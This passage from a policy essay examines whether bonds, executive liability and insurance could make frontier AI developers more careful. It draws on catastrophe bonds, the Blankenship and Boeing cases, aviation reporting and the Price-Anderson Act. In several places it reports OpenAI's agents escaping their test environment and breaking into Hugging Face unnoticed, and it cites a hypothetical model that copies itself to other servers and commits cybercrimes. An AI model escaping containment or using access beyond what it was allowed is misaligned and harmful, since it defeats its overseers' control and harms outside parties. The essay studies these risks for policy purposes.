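The judge would need access to the company's systems and the power to take its money. The embedded evaluators have only the access. Wyoming's experience suggests that a regulator may hesitate to take a bond if the loss could ruin the company. A government that depends on a company's models would have even more reason to hesitate.

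When a developer gets its bond back depends on the kind of model. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, nobody can recall them. The Future of Life Institute bill would hold the developer liable for five years after publication, and a bond could last as long. For a model that stays on the company's own servers, the bond could end some time after the company shuts it down. Lawmakers would also have to decide who lodges the bond when a company sells a model. Otherwise, developers could pass their duties to a weaker firm, as the oil companies did.

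Existing proposals contain only parts of such a scheme. The Future of Life Institute's bill would impose strict liability, making companies liable for harm they cause even if they took reasonable care, but its summary lists no bond. In Overcoming Bias' *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson suggests that people who risk a sudden jump in AI's power should have to prove in advance that they could pay damages. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) comes closest to a deposit, proposing that AI agents put up computing resources and forfeit them if they break a contract. This would help enforce an agent's contracts but wouldn't affect the developer's decision to train a dangerous model.

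### Catastrophe bonds for AI

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, have a more detailed plan for the other kind of bond. Insurers already use catastrophe bonds to pass on the risk of hurricanes and earthquakes that could bankrupt them. The AI version would work like this:

1. The developer sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate legal entity that issues the bond.
2. Investors buy the bond, and the vehicle keeps their money in safe assets as collateral.
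3. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium.
4. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the vehicle pays out some or all of the collateral and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

The coupon would include a surcharge based on a Catastrophic Risk Index, an independent score of the developer's safety practices. Reti and Weil propose building the index from the work of METR and similar evaluators.

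They assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year. Buyers of catastrophe bonds also want a margin on top, historically about 2 to 5 times the expected loss, and more when they understand a risk poorly. With a multiple of 4 to 6, the coupon is

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

Reti and Weil think that five leading developers could each pay about $10 million a year, or $50 million together. That would support about $350 million of collateral at an annual rate of 14%, or $500 million at 10%. They consider this a minimum and think the market could reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years.

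Even a $500 million bond is only half the property damage threshold in the Future of Life Institute's bill. At $10 million a life, it would cover 50 deaths. The 3,787 confirmed deaths at Bhopal would come to about $38 billion, roughly 75 times as much.

How much a bond encourages care depends on how much the developer saves by being safer, and that saving is also small. Suppose a developer with a $100 million bond halves its yearly risk of a payout from 2% to 1%. At the lower multiple, its coupon falls from 10% to 5%, which saves it $5 million a year. If the disaster would do $100 billion of damage, the same improvement is worth $1 billion a year to society, so the developer gets half a percent of the benefit. Reti and Weil themselves say that AI companies already spend hundreds of millions a year on safety research and compliance, so another $5 million would probably change little.

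The developer saves even that only if the improvement shows up in the index. If a precaution doesn't affect the index, the coupon stays the same while investors cover part of any disaster, so the developer has slightly less reason to take the precaution than it would without the bond.

The price might be more useful as information. People with their own money at stake would be estimating the risk, and executives with a low belief factor (b) might learn from their estimate. Reti and Weil say that if nobody bought the bonds at plausible prices, the risk might be higher than developers assume. A lack of buyers might also just mean that investors couldn't understand the contract.

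Papyshev, Chan and Migliorini (2026), in *AI Risk Bonds*, propose a similar security for failures of today's systems, such as an AI that exploits a loophole in its instructions or keeps giving confident false answers. They model an investor who can put a dollar in a safe asset and get back r, or buy the bond and get back R unless it pays out, in which case the investor loses everything. If q is the chance of a payout and a measures the investor's dislike of risk, the two choices are equally attractive when

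(1 − q)·(1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

For example, suppose the safe asset yields 4% and a = 2. The bond must yield about 8% if q is 1%, 12% if q is 2% and 21% if q is 4%. A developer can lower the yield on its bond by making its system safer, or by disclosing enough to make investors less uncertain about it. But the model covers only the investor's choice, so it can't be used to predict how much a developer would spend to get a lower yield.

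### Who decides when the bond pays?

Both kinds of catastrophe bond need a trigger, a definition of the event that costs investors their money. Reti and Weil compare three:

| Trigger | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A court awards damages | Accurate | Slow, so victims wait |
| A measurable event, such as an AI gaining access to more than a set amount of resources | Fast | Hard to find an event that reliably means catastrophe |
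| AI losses across the industry pass a set total | No dispute over whose model was to blame | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

They suggest combining the first two, so that a measurable event moves the money into escrow and a court ruling releases it.

Measurable triggers can be slow too. The World Bank sold pandemic bonds in 2017 that paid out only after an outbreak had met several conditions on deaths, spread and duration. Covid-19 didn't meet them until the end of March 2020, when it had already reached most of the world. This happened even though the World Bank knew much more about what a pandemic looks like than anyone knows about what an AI catastrophe would look like.

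Papyshev and colleagues let the developer define the trigger, because they think any official list would soon be out of date. They expect investors to demand a higher yield if the trigger is too narrow or too vague. That is reasonable for a vague trigger, but their own model implies the opposite for a narrow one. A narrow trigger makes a payout less likely, so investors would accept a lower yield. Victims would want a broad trigger, but they aren't party to the sale, so a regulator would probably have to set it on their behalf.

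### Market crashes and extinction

Hurricanes don't usually move the stock market, which is one reason investors like hurricane bonds. An AI disaster serious enough to trigger a payout would probably also send AI companies' shares down, so investors would lose on both at once and would want a higher coupon. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could protect themselves by betting against technology shares. That could work for hedge funds, but it makes the bond more expensive to hold. Investors could also lose money on several bonds at once. In April 2026, Artemis, a news service on catastrophe bonds, reported a warning that AI could make cyberattack losses more frequent and more likely to hit many insured companies at the same time.

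A crash is less of a problem for victims because the collateral is already in the financial vehicle. This is an advantage over a self-bond, which would be worth least just after a disaster.

Neither kind of bond can compensate anyone after human extinction. Weil accepted the same limit for liability in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), where he called such harms "practically non-compensable". He also applied the term to disasters that would stop the courts from working and those too big for any company or insurer to pay for, such as the deaths of a million people.

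The price of a catastrophe bond would also not reflect the risk of extinction. Investors who died with everyone else would be no worse off for having held the bond, so they would have no reason to charge more for a model with a 10% chance of killing everyone than for one with no such chance. Reti and Weil expect the bonds to reduce the risk of extinction anyway, by raising safety standards generally. Better containment might well prevent both large and small disasters, but a developer could also lower its coupon with precautions that only prevent accidents people would survive.

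A financial assurance bond works better here if the company forfeits it for breaking a duty, because a regulator can then take the money before a disaster. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) also proposes charging developers before any disaster, through a government fee based on experts' estimates of the risk. The money would help fund safety research. Developers would never get the fee back, as they could a deposit, so any incentive to be careful would have to come from its size. By the earlier arithmetic, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction would call for a fee of $800 billion. No company could pay that, so a fee that reflected the full danger would amount to a ban.

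## Could personal liability make AI executives more careful?

A forfeited bond takes money from a company, but the executive who made the dangerous decision may lose very little. Personal liability would let a court or regulator fine, ban or imprison that executive. Tsetis (2026) argues for it in *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, drawing on his experience as co-founder of Nutrafol, which sells hair-growth supplements. He says that being legally responsible for their safety kept him awake at night and made him willing to slow down when money was at stake. He now invests in Anthropic and xAI, so he is asking for a burden on companies he partly owns. His account of his own carefulness is weak evidence, but other industries have tried personal liability for long enough to leave a record.

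### How the company absorbs the blame

A company is legally separate from the people who own and run it. When it harms somebody, the victim normally sues the company. Shareholders can lose only what they invested, and executives don't owe the company's debts. A victim can sue an executive who personally took part in the wrong, but that case is harder to prove, and the company usually has more money.

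If a lawsuit names an executive, the company can often pay. Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, lets a company cover an officer's legal costs, settlements and even fines if the officer acted in good faith and had no reason to think the conduct was criminal. Companies usually pay the lawyers from the start and ask for the money back only if the officer is found not to qualify.

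Directors' and officers' insurance covers much of what the company doesn't pay, including cases where the company is bankrupt or the law forbids it to pay. The policies exclude deliberate crime and fraud, but typically only after a court has reached a final judgment, and most cases settle before then. The law professors Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched for outside directors of American public companies who had paid damages or settlements from their own pockets between 1980 and 2005, and found 13 cases. Outside directors don't run the company, so executives have probably paid somewhat more often.

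After the two 737 MAX crashes, shareholders sued Boeing's directors for failing to oversee safety. The case settled in 2021 for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. The directors' borne share (s) in the earlier model was therefore close to zero, apart from the damage to their reputations and the value of their stock. The insurers could have made up for this by inspecting the companies they covered, as nuclear companies inspect one another through INPO. But when law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people who buy and sell directors' liability insurance, they found that insurers did very little to monitor those companies.

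### Food, banks and mines

Tsetis had a legal reason to worry, because American food and drug law also covers supplements. Since a 1943 Supreme Court decision, prosecutors have been able to convict company officers of a misdemeanour for violations they took no part in but had the authority to prevent or correct. In 1975 the Court applied this rule, known as the responsible corporate officer doctrine, to John Park, president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and Park had left the problem to subordinates. An officer can escape conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation, but Park couldn't show this and was fined $250.

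More recent sentences have been heavier. In 2010 eggs from a company run by Jack DeCoster and his son Peter caused a salmonella outbreak that made thousands of Americans ill. Both men pleaded guilty without admitting that they knew the eggs were contaminated, and in 2015 a judge sentenced each of them to three months in prison. But prosecutors rarely use the doctrine, so a food executive's chance of prison is very small, though it was enough to keep Tsetis awake if he remembers his feelings accurately.

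Britain designed its Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators struggled to show which individuals were responsible for which failures. Since March 2016, each senior manager of a bank has had a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking the steps a person in that position could reasonably have taken. The regulators' rules also stop a bank from paying a manager's fine or insuring against it, which is the main way American executives avoid paying penalties themselves. A separate law makes causing a bank's failure through a reckless decision a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison.

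Regulators have punished few senior managers under this regime. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who wrote an anonymous letter that raised concerns about a colleague. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to make sure that the bank's main supplier was ready for a move to a new computer system in 2018. The move went badly and locked many customers out of their accounts. Abarca's case is a closer precedent for AI than most because he was fined for poor preparation, but the fine was small for a bank executive and came five years after the failure.

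American mine safety law holds directors, officers and managers personally liable if they knowingly authorise or order a violation. Its most famous case is that of Don Blankenship, Massey Energy's chief executive, who was prosecuted after the explosion at the company's Upper Big Branch mine. Prosecutors first convicted lower-ranking people, including the mine's superintendent, who got 21 months in prison, and a security chief, who got three years for lying to investigators and trying to destroy documents.

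At Blankenship's trial, prosecutors showed that he had received daily reports of safety violations at Massey's mines. They also had a 2005 memo in which he told his mine superintendents that if anyone asked them to do anything other than produce coal, such as build ventilation structures, they should "ignore them and run coal". In December 2015 a jury convicted him of conspiring to break mine safety rules, a misdemeanour, and acquitted him of felony charges of lying to investors and regulators. Six years and a day after the explosion, the judge gave him the maximum sentence of a year in prison and a $250,000 fine.

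Blankenship's pay in 2009 was $17.8 million, so the fine equalled about five days' pay. When Alpha Natural Resources, which had bought Massey, stopped paying his legal bills, a Delaware court ordered it to resume. His security chief served a longer sentence than the maximum for Blankenship's misdemeanour. Blankenship was one of very few chief executives of a large American company ever to go to prison over workplace safety, so another executive might have concluded from the case either that prison was possible or that it took 29 deaths, a damning memo and years of work by prosecutors.

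### Is the threat large enough?

The AI executive in the earlier example would lose $200 million if the company delayed a product. If this executive would pay $50 million to avoid a year in prison, a one in ten chance of a one-year sentence like Blankenship's would matter about as much as a $5 million loss, a fortieth of what the delay would cost. To match the $200 million, a ten-year sentence would have to be 40% likely if the executive skipped the delay.

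The $50 million is only a guess, and some people would pay far more to avoid prison. People who can easily afford a fine also fear disgrace. Still, the example suggests that a small chance of a short sentence would have little effect on the largest decisions, such as whether to release a flagship model on time. It could do much more to encourage small precautions, such as paying for monitoring or reading the safety team's report, because the executive gains little by skipping them.

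### What bankers did with their own money at risk

The economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran found unusually good evidence on this question by studying New England banks between 1867 and 1880. When a national bank failed, its owners could lose their shares and then have to pay in as much again. Bank managers owned shares too, so creditors could pursue their household wealth, which under the old law included most of what a wife had brought to the marriage. New state laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only for couples who married after the change. Two bankers in the same state could therefore face different losses from the same failure, depending on when they had married.

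Banks whose managers had married under new laws shielding a wife's property from her husband's creditors borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to keep renewing doubtful loans instead of admitting the loss. In the depression of 1873 to 1878, they lost more capital and deposits. Managers who married later were probably younger, which might have made them bolder, but the effect was strongest among those with relatively rich wives, who had the most wealth to protect. Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran found no evidence that the laws increased investment in the surrounding counties, so the extra risk doesn't seem to have brought a wider economic benefit. The laws protected these bankers roughly as directors' and officers' insurance protects executives now.

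Evidence from the 2008 crisis points the other way. Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong compared the home purchases of 400 people who worked in securitisation, the business of bundling mortgages into bonds, with those of 400 lawyers and 400 financial analysts whose work did not involve property. If the securitisation staff had known that house prices were about to collapse, they should have sold their homes or put off buying. They did neither in 2004–2006, and some groups bought second homes or moved to more expensive ones. Their housing investments did worse than those of the lawyers and analysts. Large bonuses may explain some of the buying, but someone who expected a crash would be unlikely to spend a bonus on a second house.

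Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz studied the chief executives of nearly a hundred American banks. If personal stakes made bankers careful, the banks whose chiefs had the strongest financial ties to shareholders should have done better in the crisis, but Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no evidence that they did and some evidence that they did worse. The chiefs didn't sell their shares in advance, and they lost about $30 million each on average.

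Shareholders can gain from risks that hurt everyone else, so a chief executive who thinks like a shareholder won't necessarily be careful to protect the public. Many chief executives had also made a lot of money before the crash. Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers, two investment banks that collapsed in 2008, had received a total of about $2.4 billion from bonuses and share sales since 2000. But the home purchases are harder to explain by selfishness, because no employer or taxpayer would cover the loss on a private house.

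The two eras probably differ in what bankers knew. A New England banker lent to local people and could tell when a borrower wouldn't repay, so his belief factor (b) was near 1 and a larger personal loss made him more careful. The securitisation staff, like Stockton Rush in his submersible, had a lot at stake but a low belief factor.

AI executives know about some dangers and miss others. Several say openly that their work might kill everyone, so ignorance is not their main problem there. But OpenAI didn't notice its agents breaking into Hugging Face while it was happening, and the threat of punishment can't make executives act on something they don't know. It could still make them pay for better monitoring, if the law punishes executives who don't monitor their systems.

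### Would fear silence the people who know?

Punishment can also cut off information. An engineer who might go to prison for a mistake has a strong reason not to write it down. James Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* describes how American aviation dealt with this. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, collects their accounts of their own errors and near-misses through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Its staff remove the reporter's identity and destroy the original report.

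The Federal Aviation Administration, which can punish pilots, may still record that a pilot who reported an incident broke a rule. But it waives the fine or licence suspension on these conditions:

- The pilot broke the rule by accident.
- The incident involved no crime, no accident and no lack of competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent the report within ten days.

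Pilots filed about 400 reports a month when the system began in 1976 and an average of more than 2,500 a month in 1995. Air traffic also grew, and nobody knows how many reports pilots would have sent without the waiver, so we can't attribute all of the increase to it. Reports at British Airways, which also promised not to discipline staff for honest reports except in rare cases, more than trebled between 1990 and 1995. The number it rated severe or high-risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Reports don't prevent accidents by themselves, though. In a Swedish study that Reason cites, a reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but didn't significantly reduce accidents. After the workers learned to recognise and interpret critical incidents, injuries became 56% less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

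Reason estimates that perhaps 90% or more of unsafe acts are blameless. To identify them, he recommends asking whether another person with the same training, in the same situation, would probably have done the same thing. If so, punishing the individual hides the fault in the system. He would still punish the reckless few, partly because their colleagues know who they are and lose faith in the rules when recklessness goes unpunished. He also notes that punishment long after the act generally doesn't improve behaviour and can cause resentment, so cases that take five or six years may do little to make people more careful.

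Tsetis wants liability for executives, who aren't the people aviation's waiver protects, but an executive's fear of liability can still affect what engineers report. If the crime is knowingly ignoring a warning, an executive is safest when nobody sends warnings, and can easily let staff know to report bad news by phone instead of in writing. By contrast, Tsetis claims that personally liable leaders make sure they hear about problems early. Both reactions are plausible, and which is more common probably depends on the legal test. Park couldn't have protected himself by learning less about his warehouse, because his crime was failing to fix something he had the authority to fix. Similarly, a British senior manager who never asks questions has not taken reasonable steps. Staley's fine also shows that a regulator can use personal liability to protect people who report problems.

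### What AI laws ask of executives

Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI developers, and the penalties fall on the company. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws, which all require large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The table also includes the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026.

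| Law | Takes effect | Maximum penalty for the company | Who must sign for safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | January 2026 | $1 million | Nobody |
| New York | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Nobody |
| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The lead outside auditor |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Most duties a year after passage | $10 million a day for breaking an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model, and $1 million a day for most other violations | The lead outside auditor or assessor |

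A $1 million fine is about one two-millionth of the stock market value that Anthropic was aiming for. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* states that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care", but that is a statement of intent about companies.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* comes closest to naming an executive. The yearly audit must assess how the company designates and empowers the senior staff who carry out its safety framework, so an auditor could report that the person in charge of safety has no real authority. But the Act doesn't make that person answerable for anything or require the chief executive to respond.

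The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to hire a licensed outside body to assess their safety at least every six months. The body's lead assessor would sign to certify that the report is accurate and leaves out nothing important, but no executive would have to sign anything comparable. It is already a federal crime to lie to a government agency, so an executive who deliberately filed a false report could face prosecution.

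Individuals do face prison under the bill in one situation. If the Secretary of Commerce finds that a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary can order the developer to suspend or restrict it, even inside the company. Anyone who wilfully breaks the order, or directs someone else to break it, could get up to ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. This is a strong deterrent because it would be clear what had to stop, and a breach would be fairly easy to prove. In the earlier arithmetic, a 40% chance of that sentence would outweigh the $200 million. But the penalty applies only after the government has noticed the danger. An executive who ignored the safety team for a year and then obeyed the order immediately would face no personal penalty under the bill.

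Other proposals go further, or appear to. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would create criminal and civil liability for developers and operators of AI agents that hack (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley's GUARD Act, which a Senate committee passed in April 2026, would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots solicit children to harm themselves (Office of Senator Hawley, 2026, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*). Because a company can't be imprisoned, those penalties would mostly be fines. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed 20-year prison sentences for developers who press ahead with superintelligence (Tom's Hardware, *Bernie Sanders proposes 20 year prison sentence for AI devs*). His proposal would enforce a ban, which is a different aim from making executives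 careful about permitted work.

The economist Dean Baker argues in *Like drunk drivers, AI CEOs should be criminally liable* (2026) that new criminal offenses are unnecessary because existing laws already cover the damage AI causes, and prosecutors need only be prepared to use them. He doesn't expect the current Justice Department to do so in the public interest. Prosecutors also had existing laws to use after Upper Big Branch, but they took more than five years to convict Blankenship, even with a memo he had written as evidence.

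### What a workable duty would look like

Since 2002, chief executives of publicly traded companies in the US have had to certify their companies' financial reports, and those who wilfully certify a false report face up to 20 years in prison. Once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, their chief executives will have to certify theirs every quarter. Requiring a similar certification for safety would be a modest legal step, though it wouldn't guarantee convictions. A jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of the hospital company HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged under the 2002 law.

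An executive's personal duty should start before any harm, because a trial after a catastrophe would come too late, and after extinction there could be no trial. Under the FRONTIER Act, when the outside assessor recommends a change, the company has 14 days to say in writing what it will do. A named executive could sign that answer and attach any unresolved objections from the safety staff. The same person could sign before a major release, or before the company begins to use a powerful new model internally. By signing, the executive would confirm that they had asked for the known problems, read them and decided to go ahead. They wouldn't be promising that the model was safe, because nobody can honestly promise that.

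The law would judge AI executives by the standard used in British banking, which is whether they took reasonable steps. Ignorance would be no excuse, since asking for bad news is a reasonable step. An honest misjudgment would bring no punishment, and a careless one might bring a fine or a ban from the industry. Prison would be for conduct that Reason puts outside the protection of a just culture, such as hiding an incident, falsifying a test or knowingly breaking an order to stop. Punishing a researcher for reporting a problem belongs on the same list. The law would also have to forbid companies to pay or insure these fines, or executives would be about as well protected as the New England bankers who married late.

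Engineers need protection that executives don't. An independent office without the power to punish, like NASA's in aviation, could receive their reports and waive penalties for honest mistakes that they report promptly. AI companies can also rely less on self-reporting than airlines could in the 1970s, because they can record what their agents do. British Airways already used flight recorders this way in the 1990s. It scanned the data for events outside safe limits, and a union representative discussed the serious ones with the crew without revealing the crew's identity to managers.

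The person who signs must also be able to stop the work. Otherwise a company could appoint a head of safety to take the blame while the chief executive sets the release date. In the case over TSB's computer system, regulators personally fined the chief information officer but not the chief executive. In an AI company, the chief executive should sign alongside the head of safety. If the head of safety refuses, the board should receive the reasons in writing and make the decision.

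The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows what such a duty might have changed. Before the test, an OpenAI executive would have had to sign a statement that someone had checked the test environment's containment and was monitoring the agents. If the checks had been reasonable and the agents had escaped anyway, the executive would have owed the public only a prompt report. If an engineer had warned that nobody was monitoring the agents, that warning would have been attached to the signed statement.

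## Could company liability and insurance do the work of shared danger?

Most accident law makes the company pay, but the executives who might sign a safety statement usually pay nothing. A company that must pay for all the harm it causes has a borne share (s) of 1, even if nobody who works there is in danger. In the earlier model, it would take as much care as a fully exposed and well-informed operator. Company liability is therefore the most direct substitute for shared danger, as long as the company can pay.

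### Companies that can't pay

The economist Steven Shavell showed in 1986 that a company takes less care when it couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose a company with $200 million could cause an accident that does $1 billion of harm. A court can take at most $200 million, so the company is judgment-proof for the other $800 million and behaves as if s were 0.2. With the earlier figures, it spends $6.9 million on care instead of $23.0 million. The accident becomes five times as likely, and the victims recover only a fifth of their losses.

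Under negligence, unlike strict liability, a company pays only if it took less care than the court thinks reasonable. Shavell showed that this gives a company with limited money a stronger reason to take care. The table applies both rules to the earlier model and assumes that the court sets the standard of care at $23.0 million, the best level for society.

| Company's assets | Care under strict liability | Accident probability | Care under negligence | Accident probability |
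|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| $200 million | $6.9 million | 5% | $6.9 million | 5% |
| $400 million | $13.9 million | 2.5% | $23.0 million | 1% |
| $1 billion | $23.0 million | 1% | $23.0 million | 1% |

Under the negligence rule, the company with $400 million meets the standard of care, because that costs $23.0 million, while skimping would cost $23.9 million in care and expected damages. For a company with less than about $370 million, skimping is cheaper.

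Frontier developers are far richer than any company in the table. Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) takes $20 billion as roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, and considers whether a bill of that size would bankrupt a developer. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could all pay it, since each has net assets in the hundreds of billions. So could Anthropic, which has about $131 billion on hand, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). But Anthropic has also committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing, and after a disaster its suppliers might claim the same money as the victims.

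The largest disasters could still cost far more than a company can pay. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) gives two for comparison: Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, and the Covid-19 pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Anthropic's cash would just cover a disaster on the scale of Katrina, but less than 1% of the cost of one on the scale of the pandemic.

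### What insurance does to care

Liability insurance can make a company less careful. If a company with $1 billion pays a fixed premium for $1 billion of cover, an accident costs it nothing. Its s falls from 1 to 0, and it has no financial reason to spend on care.

Insurers lose money when this happens, so they try to prevent it. They leave part of each loss with the customer, inspect the customer's work, charge careless customers more, and refuse to cover the most careless. If the premium follows the risk closely, insurance can solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose the law requires the company with $200 million to buy $1 billion of cover, at a premium equal to the expected loss. If the company spends $6.9 million on care, the premium is $50 million. If it spends $23.0 million, the premium falls to $10 million, so $16.1 million of extra care saves it $40 million in premiums.

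The company now has as much reason to be careful as one with $1 billion, because the premium replaces a loss it could never pay with a yearly bill it can. The law has to require this much cover, because most of it protects other people and the company wouldn't buy it voluntarily. The insurer also has to see how careful the company is, so that the premium falls with the risk. If the premium fell by only a fifth as much as the risk, the company would go back to spending $6.9 million.

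Trout argues that insurers can reduce harm overall, despite moral hazard, only if something is already making companies careless, because an insurer can't improve on a company that bears the whole loss and judges the risk correctly. Insurers must also have the means and the motive to correct the problem.

Trout thinks they can do the most good with rare, very large accidents that hurt bystanders. Customers hurt by a product can switch to a competitor's, and frequent accidents soon teach a company what it is doing wrong. Neither happens with a rare catastrophe that mainly hurts people who never dealt with the company. One of his examples is an AI model that copies itself to other servers while its developer is still testing it and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The next July, OpenAI's agents did something similar when they escaped their test environment and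 broke into Hugging Face.

Insurers can also pay for safety research that no single company would fund because the company's rivals would benefit too. An insurer that covers most of an industry gets most of the benefit through lower claims. American car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which began in 1959. Its crash tests have influenced car design for decades.

### Fuel tanks and data breaches

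Some of the best evidence that insurance can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. American owners of underground fuel tanks must show that they can pay to clean up a leak. Many states set up funds that paid for the cleanup and charged owners much the same whether their tanks were new or rusting. Michigan's fund ran out of money in the mid-1990s, and owners there had to buy private insurance, which cost more for tanks that were likely to leak.

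Haitao Yin, Howard Kunreuther and Matthew White compared leaks at these stations with leaks where a state fund kept paying. They found that the switch to private insurance reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, and saved more than $400 million. Owners mostly responded by closing or replacing old tanks before they leaked. Some of the drop may reflect unreported leaks, since an owner who pays more after a claim has a reason not to report a small one, but owners did replace tanks.

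Fuel tanks are unusually easy to insure. There are hundreds of thousands of them, they leak often enough for an insurer to learn which kinds are risky, and anyone can check a tank's age and material.

Computer security is a less encouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff argue that its history shows the limits of using liability and insurance to make AI safe. In an earlier study with Daniel Woods, they interviewed people who deal with data breaches. After a breach, the insurer often sends the company to a lawyer, who hires the technical investigators so their findings stay confidential if anyone sues. The lawyers often told investigators not to write a report, or not to recommend improvements, so the company and its insurer learned less about how to prevent the next breach.

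An insurer wants to pay out less, and preventing accidents is only one way to do that. The tank insurers had to pay for cleaning up a leak whether or not the owner had been careless, so they could save money only by preventing leaks. After a data breach, much of the cost depends on whether a victim can prove that the company was careless, so hiding the evidence can be cheaper than improving security. This is one reason Trout thinks insurance works best alongside rules that make a company pay regardless of fault.

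*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, makes two claims about cyber insurance that are hard to reconcile. It says insurers' requirements determined companies' security practices because Congress passed only narrow laws. It also says the market took about 20 years to mature and still has no good way to verify what customers do. Both could be true if insurers asked the right questions but rarely checked the answers. EconoFact adds that insurers' advice improved as incidents accumulated, but that regulators also became more active after a cyberattack on a major American oil pipeline. So insurers were probably not the only reason security improved.

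### How the United States insures nuclear accidents

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because private insurers wouldn't cover the worst accident a nuclear plant could have, and companies wouldn't build plants without cover. The Act now has three layers:

1. Each plant buys $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more than that, every company with a reactor pays up to about $166 million for each one, wherever the accident happened. It pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year. With about 95 reactors, this layer comes to nearly $16 billion.
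3. Beyond that, the companies owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

The second layer gives nuclear companies a financial interest in inspecting each other. But it gives a careless company little extra reason to take care, because the company that causes an accident pays the same charge per reactor as a careful one.

The third layer also leaves companies judgment-proof by law, since the whole scheme holds about $16 billion, far less than the 2011 Fukushima accident has cost Japan. Trout notes in his earlier paper, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, that the government used to charge each plant a fee for its protection based only on the plant's maximum power output, so running a plant more safely did not lower the fee.

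Several writers want a version of this scheme for AI. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance for frontier developers, an industry pool for recurring losses and federal reinsurance for the worst disasters. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop. With only five developers in the industry pool, each would have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear pool, an amount the richest could afford.

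However, CSIS's main aim is to help American businesses adopt AI faster. A backstop that was free to developers would do that, but it would be like the state tank funds, which paid for leaks without charging more for bad tanks. If Congress agrees to cover the largest AI disasters, it needs to charge developers according to their risk, or the backstop will make them less careful.

### Insurers are withdrawing from AI

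In April 2026, The Information reported that state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for such exclusions in 2026 and describes the industry as regulating AI by withdrawing from it. The exclusions mainly affect ordinary businesses that use AI. Specialist insurers will cover some of them, but only with limits of about $25 million to $50 million each.

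A few of these specialists do inspect what they insure. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself. Before offering cover, Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they govern their AI. But most insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, what they use them for, or whether the safety measures they describe exist.

Insurers also worry that a fault in one widely used model could harm thousands of their customers on the same day. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said that insurers can't afford to pay for a "systemic, correlated, aggregated risk". CSIS puts OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million, but the same article reports that a person familiar with the policy said it was much lower. At $10 million a life, $300 million would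 compensate for 30 deaths.

Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. Its insurance didn't cover the full amount, so Anthropic had to use its own money, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Semafor compared this shortage of coverage to the 2010s, when insurers couldn't price the risk of cyberattacks and lost heavily, then raised premiums and covered less.

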